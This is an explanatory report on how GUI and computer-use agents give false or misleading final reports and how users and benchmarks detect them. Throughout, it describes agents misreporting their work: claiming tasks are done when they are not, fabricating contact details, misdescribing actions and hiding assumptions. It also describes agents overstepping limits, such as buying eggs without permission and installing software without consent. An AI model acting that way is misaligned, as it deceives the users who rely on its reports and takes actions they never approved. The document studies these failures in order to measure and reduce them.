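# Incorrect or misleading information produced by GUI agents and how users detect it

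## What is a GUI agent, and in what ways can its report be wrong?

A GUI agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a computer's screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the set of windows, menus and buttons through which people operate software. The agent runs on a language model that can interpret images. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that can operate a computer this way, and Microsoft Research has released Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising such an agent while it works in a browser. Users hand over chores like filling in forms, collecting prices or placing orders, and may do something else in the meantime. When the agent stops, it writes a *final report* on what it did or found. For a user who was away, this may be the only account of the run.

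The final report can be wrong in several ways, and telling them apart requires some idea of how the agent works.

### The working loop

An invented errand will serve as the example. A user types: "Buy two tickets to the city museum for Saturday 14 November, for under $50." On the museum's website a Saturday ticket costs $22 and a weekday ticket $18, and every order carries a $2 booking fee, so two Saturday tickets come to $46. Going by OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, the run would go roughly like this:

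1. The user's request goes to the model.
2. The model asks for a screenshot. The harness, a program that connects the model to the computer, captures the screen and sends back an image of the museum's home page.
3. The model chooses an action, such as a click at the point where the "Tickets" button appears.
4. The harness carries out the click.
5. The harness captures the screen again and sends the model the new image, which now has a calendar on it.
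6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat: a click on 14 November, a "2" in the quantity box, and so on. At the payment page the agent should pause and ask the user to approve the $46, because OpenAI wants confirmation immediately before any financial transaction.
7. At some point the model answers with a message and requests no further action. The loop ends, and the user receives the message.

In the sample code in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, the agent's loop ends when the model requests no more tools or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. A comment in the code describes the first case as "task complete", but the code does not check whether the museum's system has an order. In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome and not to rely only on the model's final answer.

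The model also gets little feedback on its actions inside the loop. Anthropic requires the harness to return an image only when the model requests one; after a click, a short text such as "OK" is enough. That "OK" means that the click was sent, not that the museum accepted anything. OpenAI's "completed" label on a requested action means only that the model has finished writing the request, which the harness still has to execute. Models can also request several actions at once, in which case they may see only the screen after the last one.

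Screenshots are no longer a GUI agent's only source of information. OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, write short scripts that operate the interface, and one script can combine many clicks. The browser tool in Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* gives the agent the structure of the web page as well as a screenshot. The loop is the same, but the agent may then receive text that never appeared in a screenshot.

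### Four things that can come apart

In a run like this, it helps to distinguish four things: the *actual state* of the software or website when the agent stops, what the agent saw, what it did, and what it told the user. For the museum errand, the actual state is whether the museum's system holds a paid order for two people on 14 November.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents the screens and actions as one sequence, (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T), where each s is a screenshot, each a is an action and T is the number of steps. The whole sequence is the *trajectory*. It includes the actual state only to the extent that the screenshots captured it.

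A screenshot covers one moment and one part of a page, so it may well not show what the agent reports. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study of how people check Magentic-UI's work, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had to retake screenshots by hand when the system had captured the screen before the page loaded or had cited text without scrolling down to it. An agent can also report an action correctly but be wrong about its outcome. For example, it may click "Pay" on a museum's website without the museum's server creating an order.

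An agent can also find the right information but misreport it or leave it out. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, the agent had to look up how well an image-captioning model performs. It opened the abstract of the right paper, which gives an improvement of 2.8% on a captioning score called CIDEr, but reported 6.2%. In another run, for a task about neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn, the agent reached the right page of the transit authority's website and extracted the names of the maps, but left the list out of its final answer.

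### Five kinds of wrong report

*False completion* is a final report that states or implies the task is done when it is not. For example, an agent clicks "Pay" and the page reloads with a notice that the session has expired. No order has been placed, but the agent writes, "I bought two tickets for Saturday 14 November for $46." Researchers have several names for this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studies tool-calling and coding agents rather than GUI agents, uses "false success". *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which tests GUI agents, uses "silent miscompletion" and includes a run in which the agent recovered from an error in locating something on the screen but then saved a file that failed the automatic check.

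*Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025), a study of GUI agents on macOS, describes the reverse error, in which agents finish a task, fail to recognise that they have, and carry on. In the museum errand, the agent could order the tickets again for another $46, or report failure and lead the user to buy them again.

*Fabrication* is content in the report that the agent did not find anywhere. Say the purchase goes through and the agent adds that the tickets are refundable until Friday 13 November, though no page it opened mentioned refunds. This is a fabrication even if the claim happens to be true, because the agent had no source for it. Plausible fabrications are easy to miss. One agent in the Rosset study listed services available at certain UPS parcel points. None of these services appeared in the screenshots, but a human annotator initially gave the agent credit because they sounded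 like normal UPS services.

A *misread or wrongly selected fact* occurs when the source is on the screen but the agent misreads it or takes the wrong item from it. For example, the agent reads the weekday row of the price table and reports that Saturday tickets cost $18 each. The CIDEr figure is another example. Rosset and colleagues class it as a contradiction because the agent had the correct number in front of it. An agent can select the wrong item even when its procedure is sensible. One agent looking for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 within certain limits set the right filters and sorted by price, but picked a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results.

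An *undisclosed assumption* is a choice or estimate that the agent made to fill a gap without telling the user. The museum request gives no entry time or ages, and it doesn't specify whether the $50 is for each ticket or for both. If the agent books entry for 4 p.m., an hour before closing, and reports only the date and the price, the entry time is an undisclosed assumption. Agents can't avoid assumptions altogether, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accept that asking about every small choice would overburden the user. The problem is that the agent doesn't disclose the assumptions it makes. In one of their tasks, Magentic-UI had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Six participants got an answer in which the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three of them noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside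 Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents.

A *misdescribed action* is a false statement about how the agent did the task, rather than about the result. For example, an agent buys the right tickets and writes that it first compared the price with two resellers, when it opened neither site. A user who believes this has no reason to compare prices themselves. Rosset and colleagues distinguish claims about actions the agent could have taken but didn't from claims about actions that nothing in the run shows were possible. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that coding agents can also do the work successfully but describe it inaccurately.

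These kinds of error can overlap. If an agent says it has paid but never clicked "Pay", its report contains both a false completion and a misdescribed action. The kinds also describe what is wrong with the report, but not where the error arose. *HalluClear* (2026), a study of GUI agents, instead sorts errors by origin, into failures to perceive the screen and failures of reasoning, and finds that the subtypes frequently occur together.

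### Wrong actions, wrong reports and omissions

An agent can fail at a task and still report the result correctly. Suppose a user asks for two museum tickets for Saturday, and the agent clicks the wrong date and buys them for Sunday. If it reports that the tickets are for Sunday, the user can ask for an exchange. If it reports Saturday, the user finds out at the museum. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* uses "honest termination" for cases where a system explicitly gives up or runs out of its allotted steps. Rosset and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scoring. An agent that meets a login wall and clearly reports it can get full marks for its conduct even though the task counts as a failure.

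*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction in sorting Reddit users' complaints about AI agents, most of them from coding communities. It includes false claims to have completed an action but excludes a plain inability to solve a coding problem.

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. Imagine that the museum's checkout page has a pre-ticked box for a free trial membership, which renews at $60 on 14 December, and that the agent leaves it ticked. "I bought two tickets for Saturday 14 November for $46" is then true in every word, and the user still has a charge coming that they know nothing about. The 4 p.m. entry slot works the same way. Side effects of this sort are real enough: Rosset and colleagues show an agent that had to compare shipping options for a car part and put the part in the shopping cart. (They use "omission"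 in a narrower sense, for an agent that never looked at evidence it needed, such as one that ranks the hockey teams of a conference after viewing only one of its divisions.)

A report is "misleading" here if a user who relies on it ends up believing something untrue about the task. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive. Yang and colleagues likewise define unfaithful reporting by comparing claims with records, and they separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence. An agent that writes "the payment went through" after seeing only a spinning wheel has made the second kind of claim, whether or not the payment did go through.

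### What the user has to check with

Users see the final report first, and from it alone they can judge only whether the result is plausible. The system also shows them a record of the run, called the *trace*. In Magentic-UI, the trace consists of the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots that the user can open from the corresponding action. Unlike a trajectory, a trace includes descriptions and summaries as well as the screens and actions, and these can also be wrong. One participant in the Grunde-McLaughlin study added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed that three items had gone into the cart, according to the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

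Screenshots are better evidence than descriptions, but they show only what they captured. Magentic-UI also has a live view of the browser, which helps a user who is watching at the right moment. The user can see the actual state directly only in the application itself, for example in the museum account's order history, the shopping cart, or the folder where the file should be.

Checking whether an agent completed an action is often quick. A user can look in the account for two tickets for 14 November without knowing how the agent booked them. Software can also do the checking. In a practice exercise that OpenAI provides for developers, the model types a short note into a text editor and saves it, and a separate program then reads the saved file. The exercise won't start if the note is already there, so a file from an earlier run can't pass the check. Some actions leave less evidence. Sumyk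 and Kosovan give the example of an email, where logs alone may not show whether the agent sent it correctly.

Facts that the agent finds are harder to check, because its search changes nothing that the user could later inspect. To check that a Saturday ticket costs $22, the user has to go back to the price page. Checking that $22 is the *cheapest* Saturday ticket also means looking at the other offers, including any the agent never opened, which repeats much of the agent's work. A claim that something doesn't exist ("no tickets left before 4 p.m.") is even harder to check, because no single page can confirm it. Sometimes the right answer also depends on what the user meant. The Seattle Aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this differed on whether to use the average price, the maximum, or weekend prices only.

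## What wrong results have users of these agents reported?

Users of GUI agents have complained about invented email addresses, flights on the wrong dates and groceries they never asked the agent to buy. In 2025, researchers studying the unintended consequences of GUI agents in web browsing gathered many such complaints. They analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users. More than half of the posts came from four forums whose members follow AI closely: r/OpenAI (44), r/ClaudeAI (42), r/singularity (21) and r/LocalLLaMA (18). The interview guide included a question about whether a GUI agent had ever given the participant incorrect or misleading information.

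The researchers sorted the failures by the stage where they appeared. At the input stage, the agent misunderstands the request or plans badly. One interviewee wanted a spreadsheet, but the agent took the word to mean a survey and produced a questionnaire. Failures at the action stage are wrong clicks and their consequences. One agent stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. At the output stage, the agent gives false information or accurate results that are of little use. At the feedback stage, it fails to notice or recover from its own mistakes. Two posts describe an agent that kept selecting the wrong columns in a Google spreadsheet, often off by one column.

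These stages don't correspond exactly to the five kinds of wrong report. A failure at any stage can lead to a false report, and users notice some failures much more easily than others. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet and gets a questionnaire will see the problem immediately, but figures from the neighbouring column may look reasonable.

### Invented contacts, wrong dates and doubled coordinates

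In the study's clearest case of fabrication, a Reddit user wrote that the LinkedIn information and emails from the agent "were entirely made up". The Decoder's *Early users put OpenAI's ChatGPT Operator to the test with real-world tasks* probably describes the same case, although neither source makes the connection. In that article, a Reddit user asked Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, to compile information on 50 financial YouTubers, including their LinkedIn profiles and email addresses. Operator looked for the YouTubers through Bing rather than on YouTube, and had trouble finding somewhere to put the results. The user gave up after 20 minutes, when the table covered only 18 people and had incorrect contact details.

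Information can be "incorrect" without being "made up", as when an agent copies an address from an outdated page. Telling the two apart would require the agent's trajectory, so the evidence for fabrication is the user's word. Neither account explains how the user discovered the problem, but contact details are fairly easy to check, for example by opening a profile link to see whether it leads to the right person.

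The same poster, whom the study labels P3, also asked the agent to research flights for the 19th and the 26th, but the agent "at first" selected the 18th and the 27th. The study counts this as an inaccurate output. In this report's terms, it is a wrongly selected fact if the agent presented the results as flights for the requested dates. If the agent named the dates it had used, it took a wrong action but reported it correctly. P3 complained that every click and scroll took a second or two, which suggests that they were watching and saw the agent enter the wrong dates. A user who only saw the list of fares later could easily have missed that the dates were off by one day.

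In another case, an interviewee's agent opened the correct page of a university department, but all the information it retrieved after that was wrong. The agent may have misread the page or made the information up, and the interviewee's account doesn't show which. In either case, the trace would contain a screenshot of the correct page, which could make the answer look better supported than it was.

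One commenter complained that when the agent "says it's going to (637,20), it goes to (1274,40)". The actual coordinates are exactly double the stated ones, which points to a scaling problem. For example, the model may work from a screenshot at half the screen's resolution while another component converts the coordinates. The stated position would then be right for the screenshot but wrong for the user's screen. To notice the error, the commenter must have been able to compare the stated position with the real one, which most users have no reason to do.

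Another user reported that an agent accidentally ordered two items without notifying them. The study classifies this as a faulty action, but the agent also failed to report what it had done. If the user hadn't specified a quantity, the agent made an assumption without disclosing it. One interviewee had noticed that agents order too much when no quantity is specified, and that they may type "example" into an address field when they don't have the user's address. If the user had asked for one item, the agent made a mistake and misled the user by leaving it out of its report. The study doesn't give the price or explain how the user learned of the second item.

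Some complaints fit none of the five kinds. Users objected that an agent took information from a "click-baity news site" or couldn't filter out irrelevant material. The problem in these cases is the agent's choice of source. The report may match that source exactly, and then a user who compares it with the screenshot will find nothing wrong.

The study contains little about how people discovered these errors, perhaps partly because the interview guide has no question on how participants first noticed that something was wrong. The guide does include a question on whether and how they later found out the *cause* of an unexpected behaviour.

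### Eggs, parking and a darker photograph

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He gave it his address and access to grocery delivery services. Operator bought eggs without his permission and had them delivered. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, the unauthorized transaction came to $31.43, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure and promised to improve its safeguards.

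Fowler's case is mainly a wrong action, since he asked Operator for a search and it made a purchase. It is useful here because the delivery and the charge made the error hard to overlook. If Operator had only searched, as he asked, and named the wrong shop as the cheapest, no delivery or charge would have alerted him to the mistake.

*OpenAI Agent Helped Me Move* (2025) describes a week's test of Operator, in which the reviewer asked for a parking garage near a new flat. Operator suggested two and said that both were a few minutes' walk away. They were 20 and 30 minutes away on foot, and both were over the reviewer's budget. Operator had entered the wrong address. Of the five kinds, this is closest to a wrongly selected fact, though the walking times may well have been right for the address Operator entered. The user had to check the distance from the flat or notice the wrong address, because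 the garages' own pages would not have exposed the mistake. The reviewer caught it in time, but wrote that Operator's errors had nearly cost several hundred dollars.

*Failure Modes of OpenAI Operator*, a researcher's write-up with screen recordings, covers five tasks, all of which Operator failed. In one, Operator was asked to take an image from Google, reduce its brightness by 20% and increase its contrast by 15%, but it entered the wrong number. Most people would not be able to tell from the finished picture whether the brightness had dropped by 20% or 25%. The recording is much better evidence because it shows the number Operator entered.

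### A test of three agents on office tasks

The cases so far rest mostly on what individuals chose to write down. For *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents*, a student abstract for the AAAI conference, Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano (2026) ran a small planned test of three agents and kept a record of every interaction, with video. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Self-Operating Computer, an open-source project, had full access to a Mac. ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, worked in a browser with Google's applications.

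Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano wrote five tasks of increasing complexity for each of these two classes of agent, in areas such as communication, planning and responding to security threats. They ran each task five times, adding more hints to the prompt each time to find out how much guidance an agent needed. The two agents with full access completed only 28–38% of the required steps. The researchers report that agents "often hallucinated successful completion" when they had not performed the required steps. Agents also repeated errors they appeared to have detected.

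This is better evidence than a forum post because the researchers knew which steps each task required and could compare the agent's claim with the recording. It is still limited, because the paper doesn't report how many false completions there were or which agents produced them, so "often" could mean a few runs or most of them. The five runs of each task also used different prompts, so an average over them wouldn't describe any particular way of using the agent.

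Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano also found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 installed software without consent in every run of the planning tasks. If the agent then reports only that the plan is ready, its failure to mention the installation is another misleading omission.

### Lost trust and users' own precautions

Few of these accounts include how much money a wrong report cost the user. The egg purchase has an exact figure, and the parking mistake was a near miss. Users in the interview study who complained about money mostly meant the cost of running the agent. One paid almost $3 for a simple request for a cat picture. Complaints about time were more common. One user said that a task took the agent over two hours, compared with three minutes by hand. Checking the result would take additional time.

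Wrong results can damage users' trust. P3 said of the invented contacts that the agent "just outright lied", but asked only for an agent that is humbler and less definitive in its final responses when it isn't certain. An agent could report its results this way without getting any better at the task. The researchers conclude that repeated failures and security worries make people hesitant to adopt GUI agents. They also find that users often assume they are liable for an agent's errors.

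Interviewees took their own precautions. Some ran agents in virtual machines, restricted them to a single folder, or put them on a second device. Others limited spending or running time, or kept sensitive business documents away from the agent. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its reports more accurate.

More detailed instructions can help with undisclosed assumptions, since they leave fewer gaps for the agent to fill. But one interviewee pointed out that someone ordering milk tea can't know in advance every option the shop offers. When the researchers matched each type of problem to a remedy, the only one they listed for inaccurate outputs was human oversight, intervention and collaboration, so in practice the user has to check.

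Several of the users above seem to have caught errors because they were watching the agent as it worked. But when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, Isa Fulford, its research lead for the product, described it as something a user can start in the background and come back to.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Users can complain only about errors they notice, so the collection skews towards results that were obviously wrong, that someone happened to check, or that had a visible consequence, like the eggs. Users may never post on Reddit about a wrong but plausible opening time or a slightly wrong price. Complaints are therefore least likely to include the errors that matter most for this topic, which are the ones users accept.

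The people who post are also unusual. When Fowler wrote his column, Operator was available only with a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. Its first users were enthusiasts and professionals, who may be quicker than most people to spot a mistake and more eager to write about it. The 221 posts also don't each describe a separate incident. Some express fears about what an agent might do, such as wiping a hard drive, and one person can supply several examples, as P3 did. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and say they did not design it to measure how common the problems are.

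Most of the products were early ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) called Operator a research preview, and the company merged it into ChatGPT agent that July. Newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, or make them in harder tasks where they are more difficult to spot. A stated safeguard does not guarantee that an agent will follow it, since Operator was supposed to have a safety protocol when it bought Fowler's eggs. A later consumer guide from AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT also asks for permission before it makes a purchase.

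Finally, user complaints can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well. A company can measure a rate by running a fixed set of tasks. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI tested Operator on 100 sample tasks and found that it made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, before mitigations cut the rate by about 90%. But that figure counts wrong actions, whatever the agent said about them afterwards. One of the mistakes was setting a medication reminder for the wrong date, which the user might have discovered only when the reminder failed to go off.

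## How often does an agent say a task is done when it is not?

Benchmarks can be used to measure how often agents falsely claim completion, which user complaints can't establish. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a check on the result, so researchers can identify the failed runs and look up what the agent claimed in each. In two tests of GUI agents, the agent claimed completion in about nine out of ten failed runs. In an engineering benchmark, where a turn limit cut off more than half of the failed GUI runs, the agent claimed completion in 37% of all failed GUI runs. Among GUI agents, the share of completion claims that were false varies even more, from about a fifth to 94%, because it depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds.

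### Two measures that are easily confused

A false completion is a failed run in which the agent claimed to have completed the task. The *silent share of failures* is the number of false completions divided by the number of failed runs. The *false share of completion claims* is the same number divided by the number of runs in which the agent claimed completion.

The share of completion reports that are false depends on how often the agent succeeds, as well as how often it claims completion after failing. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds in 70. It claims completion in all 70 and in 80% of the 30 failures. The user gets 94 completion reports, of which 24 (about 26%) are false. If a better agent succeeds in 95 tasks and also claims completion in 80% of its failures, the user gets 99 completion reports, of which 4 (about 4%) are false.

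In general, if s is the success rate and q is the silent share of failures, and the agent claims completion whenever it succeeds, then

false share of completion claims = q(1 − s) / (s + q(1 − s)).

False claims therefore become rarer as agents improve, even if the agents get no better at recognising their own failures. For a user reading a completion report, the relevant number is the false share, which is the chance that the report is wrong. The silent share is the proportion of failures that the agent doesn't report. With the better agent, a user who checks only when it reports a problem will find one failure in 100 runs and miss four. A user who checks every completion report will check about 25 for each false one.

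### Two tests on desktop tasks

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* gives a detailed count for GUI agents. Its benchmark, ParaGUIBench, has 233 tasks on Ubuntu desktops. In 77 of them, the agent has to find an answer, such as how many 2024 issues of *Science* have a fish on the cover. The other 156 require it to change something, for example by sorting files into folders or using an online shop.

In ParaGUI, the system under test, a planner running on GPT-5.4 divides each task among up to five GUI agents, called workers, which run on ByteDance's Seed-1.8 model. The workers send back written summaries, and the planner never sees a screenshot. A worker that gets stuck can declare failure. At the end, an automatic check compares the answer or the actual state with what the task required.

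ParaGUI solved 46.4% of the tasks. In 111 of its 125 failures (89%), it gave a substantive final answer and reported success. In the other 14, it gave up or ran out of steps. If it also reported success in all 108 runs it solved, about 51% of its success reports (111 of 219) were false.

The researchers read through the failed runs and assigned each of the 111 a main cause:

- In 59, a worker got a solvable part of the task wrong. It misread a value, clicked in the wrong place, or reported that an item was "not found" when it existed.
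- In 20, the planner divided the task badly. For example, it told each worker to bookmark the cheapest item in one shop, and nobody compared the shops.
- In 13, the planner combined correct results into a wrong answer.
- In 19, a worker claimed success on a task it had not solved.

The planner was responsible for 33 of the 111, and a single GUI agent wouldn't fail in quite those ways. The researchers made this count only for ParaGUI. For agents working alone, they report the average length of failed runs, which was 37 steps for Seed-1.8 and 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also inspected Seed-1.8's early stops and found that most were confident wrong answers rather than admissions of failure.

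The 89% also includes wrong answers presented as right ones, which are not false completions in the narrow sense. Of the 125 failures, 41 were on tasks that asked for an answer.

*CURA* (2026), which proposes alarms for computer-use agents, reports on a much more successful agent than ParaGUI. That agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed completion in 64 of those failures (90%), a share very similar to ParaGUI's. Twenty of its 290 successes were correct refusals of impossible tasks. If it claimed completion in the other 270, then 64 of its 334 completion claims were false, or about 19%. A completion claim from ParaGUI was more than twice as likely to be false.

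### Websites with added obstacles

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 519 tasks across seven websites hosted by the researchers. The agents attempted each task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers had added an obstacle, such as a decoy record, a temporary server error, a hidden button, or a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. A competent user could detect and work around every obstacle. A run passed only if the website's stored data contained all the required changes and the agent had not altered anything it was supposed to leave alone.

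Six of the nine agents received the web page as text, though they still clicked and typed in a browser. The other three used the same models as three of the text-based agents but worked only from screenshots. The table shows the results with obstacles. The third column covers "belief failures", the researchers' term for failures in which the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

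| Agent | Tasks passed | Belief failures, as a share of classified failures | False share of completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 44.5% | 70.8% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 42.6% | 73.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 35.1% | 76.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, text | 15.2% | 82.7% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 31.6% | 61.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text | 28.1% | 78.5% | 58% |
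| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 13.1% | 28.0% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 5.6% | 66.2% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 15.8% | 36.6% | 65% |

Belief failures made up 75% of the text-based agents' failures but only 42% of the screenshot agents'. The screenshot agents more often got stuck, usually repeating the same action, without ever declaring the run finished. Yet for all three models, a larger share of completion claims was false in the screenshot version than in the text version. The screenshot version succeeded so rarely that most of its few completion claims were wrong.

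Four of the text-based agents declared 99–100% of their runs finished, so the share of false completion reports was about the same as the overall failure rate, and users could learn almost nothing from a report. GPT-5.4, for example, failed 65% of all runs and 65% of the runs it declared finished. Completion reports from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only slightly more informative. These two agents declared only about 65% of their runs finished, and they failed roughly 70% of all runs but 55% and 58%, respectively, of those they declared finished.

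Yin and colleagues point out that an agent can end a run this way without claiming success. They searched the agents' final reasoning for words like "saved" and "submitted", and 1,454 of the 1,887 belief failures contained at least one. But this reasoning is separate from the final report, and the search would also match phrases like "could not be saved". They also left 432 failures unclassified. Most of these ended without a declaration, so belief failures would be a smaller share of all failures than the table suggests.

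The obstacles also make the share of false completion claims higher than it would be on ordinary websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of the tasks on the unmodified sites. If it declared nearly every run finished there too, about 28% of its completion claims would have been false. In 504 of the text-based agents' 3,114 runs with obstacles, the website falsely reported success, and the agents failed 70% of those runs. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order, received the false success response, and declared the run finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

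The tasks weren't unreasonable, though. On a subset of 140, human participants passed 76.4% at the first attempt without obstacles and 66.4% with them.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Some benchmarks include impossible tasks, where the only correct result is to report failure. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on 181 tasks in Windows, some of them impossible because a file was missing, a web address was invalid or the task needed an account login. To pass these, an agent had to end the run with "FAIL" instead of "DONE". There were probably 12 impossible tasks, since scores on them move in steps of 8.33 percentage points.

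Among models without an additional agent framework, GPT-5.2 had the best result. It completed three tasks (25%) when the screenshots had numbered boxes around clickable items, and none with plain screenshots. Li and colleagues read the low scores as a strong tendency towards "hallucinated success", but the scores alone don't establish this, because they don't separate false claims from runs in which the agent used up its 20 steps without giving a verdict. GPT-5.2's rate of false completions with numbered boxes was therefore at most 75%.

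UiPath's Screen Agent, a commercial automation product, scored 50% on the impossible tasks. Li and colleagues explain that it often judges tasks incomplete. It completed 3% of the easiest feasible tasks and none of the harder ones. An agent that always reported failure would score 100% on impossible tasks, so these scores mean little without the scores on feasible ones.

The system in *CURA* has a gate that refuses tasks it classifies as infeasible. The gate refused 20 of 27 infeasible tasks and no feasible ones. The agent attempted the other seven and claimed to have completed them all. Newer models may recognise infeasible tasks sooner. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra do so quickly, while some other models keep trying for longer.

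### Agents that call tools or write code

The largest count of false completions comes from agents that don't use a screen. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent changes bookings and orders by calling software tools, and another language model plays the customer. A check of the final state determines whether the agent succeeded. To find false claims, the study sorts the agents' last messages by phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". Human reviewers agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

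The agents claimed success in 45% of their failures in the airline tasks, 48% in the retail tasks, and only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage or expose false claims. The study offers this only as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only such domain and had just 15 false successes. The share of failures that were silent also differed greatly between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

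Across the three domains, there were 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. False successes made up 36% of failures, but if the agents claimed completion in every real success, about 7% of their completion claims were false. Using the 36% as the chance that a completion claim is wrong would overstate that chance by a factor of five.

The second part of the study uses AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for shopping, music, email and payments. These agents record their own verdict, "success" or "fail", in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the dataset, because the other two record "success" whenever they finish. It also leaves out runs in which the agent stopped without recording a verdict, and including the failures among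 them would lower the share. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are also old by now.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives a more recent figure for coding agents, again without a GUI. It tests whether agents, including ones running Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, can keep building on their own code over a series of steps. About 65% of all steps failed, and in 52% of those the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. If the agents reported every successful step as complete, roughly half of their completion reports were false.

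### Why the rates differ so much

Harder tasks raise the false share because they give the agent more failures to misreport. The silent share, however, fell with difficulty in AppWorld, from 88.2% at the easiest of three levels to 70.1% at the hardest. Agents that made false claims on the easy tasks had often stopped after only a few calls to the apps. If GUI agents behave similarly, they will fail less often on simple tasks but will be less likely to tell the user when they do.

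An agent also needs a way to declare failure. Without one, it can only finish or be cut off, and a high share of its failures will be silent however capable the model is. But agents that have this option seldom use it. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, agents declared failure in 5% of 3,366 failed runs. They declared completion in 49%, and nearly all the rest hit the turn limit.

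Turn limits have a large effect on the share of failures that agents report as completed, because an agent that runs out of turns never gets to make a claim. In the main evaluation of *EngiWorld*, 55.3% of failures through the GUI hit the turn limit and 37.0% ended in a declaration of completion. With a command line instead of a GUI, the figures were 35.9% and 60.6%. The low rate of false claims through the GUI is mostly due to the turn limit rather than to honesty. When runs that hit the limit are excluded, agents declared completion in 83% of GUI failures and 95% of command-line failures.

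*DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, reports a similar split. The agent declared the task complete in 58.3% of failed runs and used up its budget in the other 41.7%.

Stronger agents may therefore have a higher silent share than weaker ones. In *CURA*, a small 7-billion-parameter model reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs, including 15 in which it had completed the task. The strong agent ran out of steps in only six of its 71 failures. The worked example holds the silent share at 80% while the success rate rises, but in practice the share could rise too, as agents get stuck less often and instead finish tasks incorrectly.

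Scoring rules also affect how often a claim of completion counts as false. Under all-or-nothing rules, a small omission is enough. One task used by Yin and colleagues is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, and an agent that marks only four fails. ParaGUIBench likewise requires every expected item and nothing extra. A user might forgive some of these errors. *LegacyWorld* (2026) avoids a single success score and also records whether the agent left the system in an acceptable state, since a run that fails safely may be preferable to one that reports success but leaves incorrect data behind.

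The rule for what counts as a claim can change the result just as much. In tau2-bench, 361 of the 1,730 failures ended with a message that the phrase search couldn't classify. If all 361 were false claims, the silent share would be 56% instead of 36%. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge the outcomes. Its judgments agreed strongly with those of two people on 100 tasks, but none of those tasks was impossible.

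### Models released since summer 2026

Most of the GUI agents in these counts run on models that have since been replaced, but *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests agents on scientific software using newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Its failure analysis covers 66 runs on geoscience tasks, of which 53 failed. Thirteen failed mainly because the agent stopped before finishing the work. Seven of those 13 runs were on the same task, digitising buildings. In six of the seven, the agent traced mainly the large buildings and reported the task as complete; GPT-6 Astra was the exception. Each model attempted each task only once, so the data are too limited to rank the models or estimate how often any of them makes false claims.

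Success rates on difficult tasks also remain low enough for false claims to be common. According to *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting fully completed 29 of 105 tasks (27.6%) in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, using both terminal commands and the GUI. The paper doesn't report a silent share for these runs, but if it were 80%, as in the worked example, about two-thirds of the agent's completion claims would be false.

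GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may also be harder to spot than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 most often misread the task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had more trouble with outputs that looked correct but weren't precise enough. GPT-5.6 Sol also put the right content in the wrong place more often, in 10.5% of cases compared with 3.9% for GPT-5.5. A user who only glanced at the finished file could easily mistake either kind of error for a success.

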